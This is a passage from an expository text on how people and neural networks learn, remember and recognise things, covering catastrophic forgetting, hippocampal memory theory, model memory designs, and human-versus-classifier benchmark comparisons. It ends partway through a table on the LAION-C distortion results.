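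A single pass through the new sums cut the network's accuracy on the old ones from 100% to 57%, and a second cut it to 30%. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes and 1% after another five, and that the network soon could not answer any of the old sums. People who learn a list of word pairs and then a second, conflicting list forget the first much more gradually.

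A network with two weights can lose one fact when it learns another. Its output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. Fact A is that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and the weights (1, 1) achieve this. Fact B is that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Training on B alone changes only the first weight, because the second input is 0, and the weights end at (3, 1). The network now gives the correct output for B, but its output for A is 4 instead of 2.

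The network could store both facts, since the weights (3, −1) give 2 for A and 3 for B. Training that alternates between A and B, called interleaved learning, finds these weights because each round of practice on A corrects the error introduced by the previous round on B. Forgetting would not have occurred if A and B had used different weights, and French argued that this kind of overlap inside a network is the main cause of the problem.

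In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) thought McCloskey and Cohen had overstated the problem. They repeated the experiment and got the same collapse, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 2.8 after five passes. But when they let the network practise the old sums again alongside some new ones containing a 3, its accuracy on the old sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. It relearned them faster than it learned the 3s, so the weights must have kept some trace of them. Children also go back to their old sums from time to time, which McCloskey and Cohen's network never did.

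The relearning result is good evidence that a system can answer wrongly and still have the memory. It is not conclusive, because later experiments found cases where the old learning was gone. It also doesn't help much with remembering Otto, since a system that has to meet him again before it can recognise him has failed the test.

Another objection, more important for today's models, is that a network forgets much less if it has first learned from a broad sample of the same subject. Several researchers found this, and in some experiments the interference disappeared. The network has already learned the subject's regularities, so new examples mostly fit them. General-purpose models start with very broad training, which should reduce forgetting when they learn a new fact that resembles old ones. I don't expect the same protection for Otto's name and owner, because they don't follow from any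 regularity.

### Two learning systems

People learn arbitrary facts after one exposure and keep most of their old knowledge. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that people do this with two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores individual events quickly. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, builds up general knowledge slowly.

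Much of the evidence comes from amnesia. Surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM could barely form new memories of events and had lost his memories of the preceding weeks and months, but his older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. Patients with this kind of damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure while watching it in a mirror.

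The losses suggest that memories gradually become independent of the hippocampus. Experiments on rats count against the alternative explanation that people hold two copies from the start, one of which fades faster. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better, even though their memories had more time to fade.

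In Ines's case the theory would work like this:

1. The meeting in the park produces a pattern of activity across her neocortex, which represents the dog, Tom and the place.
2. Her hippocampus stores a compressed version. Only a few of its neurons are active for any one event, so two similar dogs overlap very little.
3. When she later sees part of the scene, such as the dog, the hippocampus completes the pattern in much the same way as a Hopfield network and reactivates the rest in the neocortex.
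4. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays the event among many others. Each replay changes the neocortex slightly, until the neocortex can produce the memory without help.

Replay is a form of interleaved learning, so it protects old knowledge in the same way as alternating between facts A and B. Learning slowly also helps a network pick up similarities between things. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. Over 500 passes through the whole set, it developed similar internal codes for similar living things, although nobody had labelled which ones were similar. Codes like these allow a learner to guess that an unfamiliar bird probably has feathers. Large changes to the network after each new fact would have disrupted these codes.

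Replay was the least certain part of the theory in 1995. Researchers had recorded groups of hippocampal cells that fired together while rats explored and again when the rats slept afterwards, but they had little direct evidence that the neocortex learned from this activity. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) reports stronger evidence from mice, whose lasting memory suffered when researchers blocked the output of one part of the hippocampus after a learning session.

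Kumaran and colleagues also revised the theory in response to two findings that did not fit it. One was that the neocortex can quickly learn new information that is consistent with what it already stores. Its slow learning therefore depends on the information being unexpected and is not a fixed property of the tissue. This agrees with the experiments on networks with broad earlier training.

The other finding was that the hippocampus can generalise to some extent. People who learn that A goes with B, and separately that B goes with C, can infer that A goes with C. The revised theory explains this by letting one retrieved memory serve as the cue for the next. Ines did something similar in the shop when Otto reminded her of Tom, and Tom reminded her of another city. Kumaran and colleagues added that replay can favour rewarding or new events rather than match how often each event occurred, so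 a single important meeting may be replayed more often than a hundred dull ones.

These revisions weaken the strict division between a fast store for episodes and a slow one for knowledge. Some evidence also suggests that the details of an event depend on the hippocampus for as long as they are remembered. The central argument still holds because it applies to networks in general. A system that makes large changes to shared weights for each new event will damage what those weights already store.

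### Three places to keep something new

A current model can store information about Otto in its context window, in external memory or in its weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods by how a system writes, finds, updates and deletes a memory.

Storing information in the context window is easy, because the model only has to calculate keys and values for each new token and keep them. Using that information takes more work. With standard attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a window of 100,000 tokens requires 100,000 comparisons in every attention head. Berman and Deng (2026) argue in *Good Memory Has ECC* that a measure of memory should include this work. If a test measured only accuracy, a system with no memory could get a perfect score on questions about a book by rereading every page.

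With external memory, the harness has to select what to save before anyone knows what will matter. If it saved no note about the dog in the park, no later search will find one. Another network can convert each note or photograph into a list of numbers, so that the harness can fetch the entries whose numbers best match those of the new photograph instead of searching by keyword. This resembles the first step of a modern Hopfield update, except that the harness copies the best few entries into the context window instead of averaging them all.

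To avoid catastrophic forgetting when they change the weights, developers can mix the new material with old training data, but then they have to keep the old data and process it again. Information stored in the weights is also hard to inspect. If Tom wanted a system to forget his dog Otto, someone could delete the line about Otto if it were stored in a file, but no single weight holds that information.

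| Place | Writing | Finding | How long it lasts | Correcting or deleting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | Calculate keys and values for each token | Attention | Until it leaves the window | Remove the text |
| External memory | Save a note, photograph or record | Search, then copy into the window | Until someone deletes it | Edit the entry |
| Weights | Train on the new material | Automatic whenever the model runs | Until later training disturbs it | Hard to do without side effects |

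External memory clearly resembles the hippocampus, and the weights resemble the neocortex. Kumaran and colleagues drew a similar parallel in 2016, when networks with separate memory modules were new. However, the usual set-up has no equivalent of replay, because the notes accumulate in a file without changing the weights. Han and colleagues also warn that terms from psychology are useful for describing designs but are not evidence that a model remembers as people do.

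### Designs that learn while in use

Some recent designs let part of a network change after training. Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented in *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* (2025), combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a second, smaller network that acts as a longer-term memory. The smaller network's weights change as it reads. For each new token, it goes through these steps:

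1. Titans calculates a key and a value, as attention does.
2. The memory network tries to predict the value from the key, and the error shows how unexpected the token was.
3. The program changes the memory network's weights to reduce this error, so surprising tokens leave a bigger mark. Part of the previous change carries over, which helps the network to store what comes just after a surprise.
4. The program shrinks the old weights by a variable amount, which makes room by forgetting.

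To recall something, Titans feeds a query through the memory network without changing it. In symbols, the update is

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

where $M_t$ stands for the memory's weights after token $x_t$, $S_t$ for the change, and $\nabla \ell$ for the direction in which the error grows fastest. The numbers $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ control how much of the last change carries over, how strongly the new token counts, and how much the memory forgets. Titans learns during training how to set them for each token.

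Both main ideas in Titans resemble earlier work. In 1990 Chris Kortge reduced catastrophic forgetting by making larger weight changes for more novel inputs, and capping the weights in Hopfield's network let new patterns replace old ones. Titans' memory stays the same size however much input it processes, so it avoids the growing computation that a long context window requires. But Titans has to do a small amount of training for every token, and its memory loses detail as it fills up. The memory also covers only one stretch of input. For Titans to recognise Otto months later, a harness would have to save the changed weights and reload them.

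*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Jessy Lin, Luke Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to make lasting changes to a model. The model contains a memory layer, a large table of slots that each hold a key and a value. Each token uses only a few slots. To teach the model a new fact, the program runs the relevant text through it and counts how often the text uses each slot. It compares these counts with how often ordinary training text uses the same slots. It then trains only the slots that the new text uses unusually heavily and leaves every other weight unchanged.

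This is French's remedy on a much larger scale. New knowledge cannot overwrite old knowledge if the two use different weights. Lin and colleagues still found some forgetting, but much less than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method requires a model with a built-in memory layer, a record of which slots ordinary text uses, and a round of training for each batch of new facts. Somebody also has to choose which facts to train on, and when Ines met Otto, nothing indicated that he would be worth remembering.

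## Experiments on how people recognise and remember

Psychologists have mostly studied separately the different parts of what Ines did. They have measured how fast people recognise things, how many things they remember, how the surroundings affect them, and how much they learn from one example. Their volunteers usually know they are in an experiment, and many try hard to remember, which Ines did not do in the park.

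### How fast people recognise things

In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs at volunteers for 20 milliseconds each. The volunteers had never seen the photographs before and had to respond only if one contained an animal. Scalp electrodes showed that brain activity for photographs with and without animals began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. According to Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, people get about 94% of such photographs right. Macaque monkeys get about 90% right and respond faster.

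The signal shows that the brain has started to treat the two kinds of photograph differently by 150 milliseconds, but not that the person has recognised an animal. Photographs with and without animals also differ in simpler ways; landscapes, for example, often have a strong horizon. *Timecourse of neural signatures of object recognition* (Johnson and Olshausen, 2003) removed these differences by showing a new word, such as "dog", before each picture. The same picture matched the word for some volunteers and not for others, so any difference in brain activity had to come from recognition. Such differences appeared between about 150 and 300 milliseconds, and came later when the person was slower to respond. The earlier signal, at about 137 milliseconds, appeared only when the two sets contained different pictures.

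In 150 milliseconds, signals barely have time to pass through the visual system once, and many researchers took this as evidence that people recognise objects in a single forward pass, much as a plain classifier does. With up to 300 milliseconds, later stages could send signals back to earlier ones. People also take longer to recognise harder images, as the review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* notes, whereas a plain classifier does the same amount of calculation for every image.

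The earliest reliable hand responses come about 260 milliseconds after the picture appears, and the average in Macé and colleagues' experiments was about 390 milliseconds. Eye movements towards an animal can start after 120 milliseconds, according to *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*. This is earlier than the brain signal that Thorpe and colleagues measured, so simple cues are probably enough for a good first guess. Johnson and Olshausen mention that overall image statistics can sort animal from non-animal pictures with 80% accuracy, without any recognition of objects.

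Practice does not seem to speed up categorisation much. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on the same photographs for three weeks, and the participants still categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones.

What does slow people down is having to rule out similar things. In Macé and colleagues' experiments, people took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to decide that a picture showed a dog or a bird than to decide that it showed an animal. The delay disappeared when none of the other pictures contained animals. Picking out Otto from other terriers presumably takes longer again, at least for someone who isn't a dog expert. (Experts recognise a breed as fast as they recognise a dog.)

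### Ten thousand pictures

Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, at a rate of 2,000 a day. He then gave them 160 pairs, each with one old photograph and one new one, and asked which looked more familiar. They made 27.2 mistakes on average, so they chose correctly 83% of the time.

Standing corrected for guessing by assuming that people either remember a picture and choose it, or guess and are right half the time. Each wrong guess then implies one lucky guess, so 27.2 mistakes imply 54.4 guesses. The other 105.6 answers, or 66%, came from memory. If the students remembered the same share of all 10,000 photographs, they remembered about 6,600.

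For a test with any number of choices, the correction is

$$m = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers, $k$ is the number of choices and $m$ is the estimated share remembered. With two choices and $p$ = 0.83, $m$ is 0.66. With six choices, the same 83% would give 0.80, because lucky guesses are rarer.

The assumption that people remember a picture either fully or not at all is doubtful. In *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*, Williams, Robinson and colleagues asked people how confident they were and found that working memories vary continuously in strength. If long-term memories do too, 6,600 is a convenient way to express a test score rather than a count of pictures stored in the brain.

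Standing also varied the number and kind of items. Each time the number of pictures doubled, people remembered about 1.9 times as many, so the share they remembered fell slowly. Out of 1,000 items of each kind, people remembered 615 words, 770 ordinary photographs (such as a dog) and 880 vivid ones (such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth). Standing extrapolated that people would remember 731,400 out of a million vivid pictures, but the largest vivid set he tested had 1,000. One volunteer, whom Standing tested separately, remembered only about 250 out of 1,000 ordinary photographs.

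### How much detail people remember

Standing chose the new pictures at random, so a student could often succeed by remembering only "a wedding" or "a beach". That would not be enough to tell Otto from another grey terrier. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) therefore made the choices harder. Fourteen adults looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. The test paired each old object with a different kind of object, a similar object of the same kind, or the same object in another state, such as a door that had been closed and was now open. The adults did not know which objects would be tested or which details would matter, yet they were right about 87% of the time even on the last two kinds of pair.

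The volunteers had two advantages. They were trying to remember every detail, and nearly all of the 2,500 objects were of different kinds, so few memories interfered with each other. In *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*, Konkle, Brady and colleagues tested the second advantage by showing people up to 16 objects of the same kind. Accuracy fell, but only to 82%. People can therefore remember many similar things in some detail, at least for a few hours.

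Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, repeated Brady and colleagues' experiment with 28 people and 910 objects and found the same pattern but lower scores. They also showed the same people one picture at a time and asked whether it was old or new. In this test, people correctly recognised only 60% of the old objects. This test is closer to what happened to Ines, who saw one dog in the shop and did not have to choose between two.

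Cunningham and colleagues concluded that people often remember the gist but not the detail. That is plausible for similar objects, but the 60% partly reflects people's caution about calling an object old. They wrongly said "old" to only about 8% of objects of completely new kinds, and once both types of error are counted, they could tell old objects from these new ones about as well as in the paired test. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* warns that scores on old/new tests depend heavily on assumptions about the underlying memories, which nobody can observe directly.

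How well people remember pictures also depends on effort. Dayan, Kreichman and Gilaie-Dotan (*During less engaging encoding conditions visual long-term memory is more limited*, 2026) used some of Brady and colleagues' pictures but had people look at them in a less engaged way. With 180 pictures and six choices, accuracy was 41% when the wrong answers were similar to the right one.

| Experiment | Pictures seen | Wrong answers in the test | Choices | Correct | After correction for guessing |
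| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | 10,000 | Random photographs | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,500 | Different kind of object | 2 | 92.5% | 85% |
| | | Similar object | 2 | 87.6% | 75% |
| | | Same object, other state | 2 | 87.2% | 74% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 910 | Different kind of object | 2 | 88% | 76% |
| | | Similar object | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| | | Same object, other state | 2 | 73% | 46% |
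| Dayan and colleagues | 60 | Not similar | 2 | 91% | 82% |
| | | Similar | 2 | 86% | 72% |
| | 180 | Not similar | 6 | 55% | 46% |
| | | Similar | 6 | 41% | 29% |

The last two rows are probably the best guide to what people retain from an ordinary day, and they are much less impressive than Standing's 6,600. But people also remember some of what they ignore. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017) told volunteers to attend to words printed over pictures of objects, then gave them a surprise test on the pictures. The volunteers did substantially better than chance.

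### How many faces people know

All these experiments tested memories that were hours or days old. Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, estimated how many faces people accumulate over years. They gave 25 people an hour to list everyone they knew personally whose face they could picture or expected to recognise, and another hour to do the same for famous people. The lists averaged 362 and 290 names or descriptions. People were still adding to them when time ran out, so Jenkins and colleagues extrapolated to 549 and 395, or 944 in total.

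People recognise many more faces than they can list. To find out how many more, Jenkins and colleagues showed the same volunteers two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures, and counted a face as known only if the volunteer recognised both. Volunteers recognised about 4.6 faces for each one in this set that they had listed. Scaling up each person's total in this way gave an average of 4,240, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000. Individual estimates ranged from about 1,000 to nearly 9,000.

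The method assumes that people forget to list friends and neighbours as often as they forget to list actors, which may be wrong. Jenkins and colleagues wanted only the right order of magnitude, and the estimate seems good enough for that. Some people are far outside the range. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, a survey of people with lifelong face blindness, the median respondent thought they could reliably recognise seven faces out of context.

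### Fitting and unfitting scenes

Stephen Palmer (1975), in *The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects*, showed people a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then flashed a drawing of one object. People identified objects that fitted the scene, such as a loaf of bread, about 80% of the time, and objects that did not, such as a mailbox shaped much like the loaf, about 40%.

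In *Scene Perception* (1982), Irving Biederman and colleagues named an object, flashed a scene for 150 milliseconds, then marked a spot and asked people whether the object had been there. Some objects floated in the air, were the wrong size or did not belong, like a fire hydrant in a kitchen. People missed these objects more often than normal ones. An object that did not belong disrupted recognition about as much as one that floated, so people must take in the meaning of a scene very quickly.

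Guessing is a problem here too. People who glimpse a blur in a kitchen and are asked whether they saw a loaf may say yes because kitchens usually contain bread. In *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?*, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson (1998) had people choose between two objects that both fitted the scene, or two that both did not, so the scene gave no clue to the answer. The advantage for fitting objects disappeared. Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter (2004) asked people to name objects in photographs, and people again did better when the object fitted its background. However, free naming leaves more room for guessing than a choice between equally plausible objects.

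It is still unclear how much the scene changes what people see and how much it changes what they guess. This may not matter much for comparisons with machines, since people rely heavily on guessing from the surroundings to recognise things in poor light or at a distance. Using the background to guess therefore does not by itself make a machine's recognition different from a person's.

The setting can also affect whether people remember something. The psychologist George Mandler described seeing a familiar man on a bus and only later working out that he was the butcher. Ines had the same difficulty with Otto, whom she had met in a park. In a famous experiment, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley (1975) reported that divers recalled more words when tested where they had learned them, whether underwater or on land. But when Jaap Murre repeated the experiment in 2021, he did not find this pattern.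 Experiences like Mandler's are common, but the diving experiment is weak evidence for how strongly a place affects memory.

### Learning from one example

In *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett studied how three- and four-year-olds learn a word they hear in passing. A nursery teacher asked a child to fetch the "chromium" tray, not the blue one. The other tray was olive green, so the child could bring the right one without knowing the word. About a week later, roughly half the children had learned something about "chromium", though some had learned only that it named a colour.

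Lori Markson and Paul Bloom (1997) found that children and adults could still pick out an object a month after hearing its made-up name, "koba". They were about as good at remembering which object had come from the experimenter's uncle, which is similar to remembering that Otto belongs to Tom. This suggests that people's ability to learn a word from so little doesn't come from a special system for words.

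Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson (2008) gave two-year-olds a new word and several objects, and the children usually chose the object it named. Five minutes later, the children had forgotten most of what they had learned. Working out what a word means is different from remembering it, so a test of one may reveal little about the other.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake et al., 2015) tested only the first kind of ability, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Adults saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find another person's drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. They chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing. People could also draw new versions of a character after seeing it once, and invent characters that seemed to belong to a given alphabet.

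The example stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember it. The adults had also spent decades reading and writing, and knew that the thickness of a line doesn't matter but an extra stroke does. Omniglot therefore measures how well people can extend what they know to a new case, as Ines did with Otto.

### Errors people make

The associations that let Otto remind Ines of Tom can also produce false memories. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read lists of words to people, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired", all related to "sleep", which was not on the list. Many people later recalled hearing "sleep", and on a recognition test they said they had heard it about as often as they did for words that were on the list.

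Miller and Wolford (1999) objected that nobody knew how people would have responded if "sleep" had been on the list. They added lists that did include such words, and argued that people may be more willing to call a word "old" when it fits the theme. This explains the recognition results better than the recall results, since people who recall "sleep" produce the word themselves. How often people falsely remember words also depends on the lists and on what people do with them. In *Encoding strategy affects false recall and recognition*, which used words from the same category, people who whispered the words falsely recalled 8% of the related words. Those who formed mental images falsely recalled 1%, and remembered almost twice as many of the words that were on the list.

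People can also miss large changes in front of them, an effect called change blindness. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998), a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions. Two people then carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different man took the stranger's place behind it. Eight of the 15 pedestrians continued without noticing. *Task-specific modulation of memory for object features in natural scenes* reports that people viewing pictures of such scenes detected only 60% of changes to an object's colour or to a whole object over short intervals.

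People can see an object thousands of times and still not remember its details. In *Long-term memory for a common object*, Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams (1979) asked Americans to draw a penny from memory. The typical person put only three of the eight main features in the right place. Fewer than half could pick out the correct drawing from 15. People rarely need these details, because colour and size are enough to tell a penny from other coins. William Marmie and Alice Healy found in 2004 that people can learn the details in a short period of deliberate study.

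People have trouble matching unfamiliar faces even when they don't have to remember them. Vicki Bruce and colleagues (1999) showed people a face from a good-quality video beside ten photographs. When the right photograph was among the ten, people chose the wrong one or none about 30% of the time. In 2011 Rob Jenkins gave British volunteers 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to make one pile per person. They typically made seven or eight piles, while Dutch volunteers, who knew the faces, nearly always made two. People recognise a face well once they have seen it many times in different conditions, but do surprisingly badly after a single view.

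Ines had met Otto only once, so he was more like a stranger to her than a friend, and many people would not have recognised him. Ordinary people can recognise and remember many kinds of things and learn quickly, but they also make mistakes. A machine could match them even if it sometimes failed to recognise a dog like Otto, provided it could also learn new words, use the setting, and remember thousands of faces for years. A machine that remembered every terrier it met but could do nothing else would be better than Ines at that one task but far less capable overall.

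## Classifiers and people tested on the same photographs

The first widely quoted comparison of classifiers with people used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2014 the organisers of its annual competition put the human error rate at 5.1%, and a network beat that figure within months. Later experiments showed that the networks of that time were still worse than humans at recognising objects, although many people had concluded from the ImageNet result that they were as good. Newer networks have since compared better with humans.

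### One person and 1,500 photographs

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, explains where the 5.1% came from. Each photograph has one official label, and a competitor may give five guesses. An answer counts as wrong only if none of the five matches the label.

To test people, the organisers built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. One person practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more, averaging about one a minute, though some breeds of dog took several minutes. This person got 5.1% of the 1,500 wrong, compared with 6.8% of the same photographs for GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014.

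A second person, who had practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The "human error rate" is therefore the score of one well-practised person. Someone with no practice would do much worse, mostly because 1,000 categories are hard to keep in mind.

The person and the network also made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of the person's mistakes came from confusing closely related animals (the list of categories includes more than 120 dog breeds), and another 24% came from overlooking a category. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects, colour-filtered photographs, and drawings, statues and toys. None of the person's mistakes happened because an object was small or thin, or because it was a drawing or a toy. The competition gave little weight to abilities that almost everyone has, compared with knowledge that few people have.

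In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), 0.16 percentage points below the human rate. That gap meant very little, since a rate estimated from 1,500 photographs has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Later networks scored clearly better than the human rate. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error was 3.57% at the end of 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest.

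The Microsoft researchers warned that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Their network made no mistakes in 113 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

The labels were also a problem. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the photographs that most researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, a third of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list of labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of photographs with several listed objects, the official label did not name the object people considered the main one.

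A network, unlike a person, can learn such habits from the training photographs, which have the same kind of labels, and this seems to have happened. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected better labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* and found that the recent gains in accuracy were much smaller than reported. Volkov and colleagues' corrections raised the scores of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2% and those of general-purpose models by 5–6%, as one would expect if the classifiers had already learned some of the errors.

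In 2019 another group built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet dropped by 11–14% on the new set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that people did about equally well on both sets. The 2024 paper links the networks' drop to photographs with several valid labels, so part of it may come from scoring. Still, the result was an early sign that a small distribution shift could lower networks' accuracy without affecting people's.

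### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Photographs posted online tend to show objects the usual way up and in their usual places. To remove this regularity, Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes, with an app that showed them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 photographs include chairs lying on their backs. Of the 313 kinds of object, 113 also appear in ImageNet, so the researchers could test existing classifiers on these without further training. The classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

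Some of ObjectNet's labels were doubtful too, but Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts notes that a substantial drop remained after another researcher, Ali Borji, accounted for them.

ObjectNet changes the pose, the viewpoint and the room together. Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona came closer to isolating the background in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) by using camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph any animal that walks past. They trained a network to identify the animals in photographs from some of the cameras. It got about 19% of new photographs from those cameras wrong, and about 41% of photographs from other cameras, although the species were the same. They also tested a commercial system, which labelled a cow in a pasture correctly, but for a cow on a beach its top labels included the water and left out the cow.

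In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos tested object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room, and moved it around. In some positions, the detector missed the elephant or mislabeled it. It also changed the labels of other objects in the room or stopped detecting them, even when the elephant did not cover them.

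This last experiment is weaker evidence about scene context than it looks. A pasted elephant has unnatural edges and the wrong lighting, and either could cause a network to make errors even if the surrounding scene had no effect. Biederman's experiments showed that people also miss objects that don't belong when they see a scene for only a fraction of a second. However, a person with time to look would see the elephant, whereas more time doesn't help a detector.

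### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues attributed these failures to shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training photographs, and on test photographs from the same source, but stop working when conditions change.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 of cats. In 95% of the dog photographs the animal is on grass, and in 95% of the cat photographs it is indoors. The rule "grass means dog, indoors means cat" is right 95% of the time on both the training photographs and held-out ones. Nothing in training favors a rule about ears and muzzles unless it scores better than the grass rule. But the grass rule gets every photograph of a dog in a shop wrong, because the dog is indoors.

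Real networks learn a mixture of cues, so they rarely fail this completely. Besides surroundings, they can also rely on texture. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise an object by its shape or its surface. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over a picture. Nearly all image classifiers were CNNs at the time.) They used software that repaints one picture with the texture of another to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A person still sees a cat, but a standard network called ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and had no kind of cat among its top three answers.

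People and neural networks sorted 1,280 pictures, which combined the shape from one image with the texture from another, into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22% of the time.

The researchers then retrained the same type of network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. Texture no longer indicated the category, and the network chose the shape about 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training photographs, where texture is a good guide, and the network's design did not make it unavoidable. This is good evidence for the shortcut explanation, because removing the suspected shortcut changed the behaviour as predicted.

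Comparisons like this can also go wrong. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small crop cut people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but the machines' by only 14, and the researchers concluded that people use features that machines lack. But they had chosen the crops at the point where people failed. When others used a network to choose the crops, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's. The pictures with conflicting textures avoid this problem because nobody picked them based on who got them wrong.

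### Distorted photographs before 2025

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) also compared people with networks on blurred, noisy, faded and otherwise damaged photographs. People did better on nearly every type of damage. A network trained on one type outperformed people on that type but barely improved on others. Training on scattered black and white dots, for instance, did not help with ordinary grainy noise, although the two look much alike to people.

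By 2021 the best models had mostly caught up with people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and silhouettes, and collected 85,120 human answers. The best models beat people on most of the sets. The amount of training data mattered most. Standard networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures did far better than the same kinds of network trained on about one million. A newer design, the vision transformer, also helped.

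People had a disadvantage in this experiment because they saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds before a patch of noise replaced it to cut short any further processing in the brain. Most networks of the time made a single forward pass, so limiting people to a brief look made the comparison fair, but the experiment did not test what people could do with a few seconds.

A more basic problem was that nobody knew any longer whether the damaged photographs were new to the models. ImageNet's mostly clean pictures contain little blur or noise, so testing a network trained only on them with blurred or noisy photographs measured how well it handled unfamiliar kinds of images. Later models were trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blurry, grainy and badly compressed photographs are common. A high score could mean that a model handled unfamiliar damage well, or merely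 that its training data had included similar damage.

### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to test classifiers on image distortions they were unlikely to have seen in training. The name comes from LAION, a huge public collection of pictures from the web. When the researchers searched it for the types of damage in the standard older test, ImageNet-C, they easily found examples, so they invented six distortions that hardly anyone would put online. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair, boat and fruit, which made about 131,000 pictures. Random guessing would get 6.25% right.

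The researchers tested 58 vision models. They also had 19 students each label 600 pictures in a dark room, 11,400 in all. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the 2021 experiment, and the students then had two seconds to click on a category. The students earned a bonus for doing well.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. The best model differs by distortion, but the overall score of 67.5% comes from a single model.

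| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another small picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
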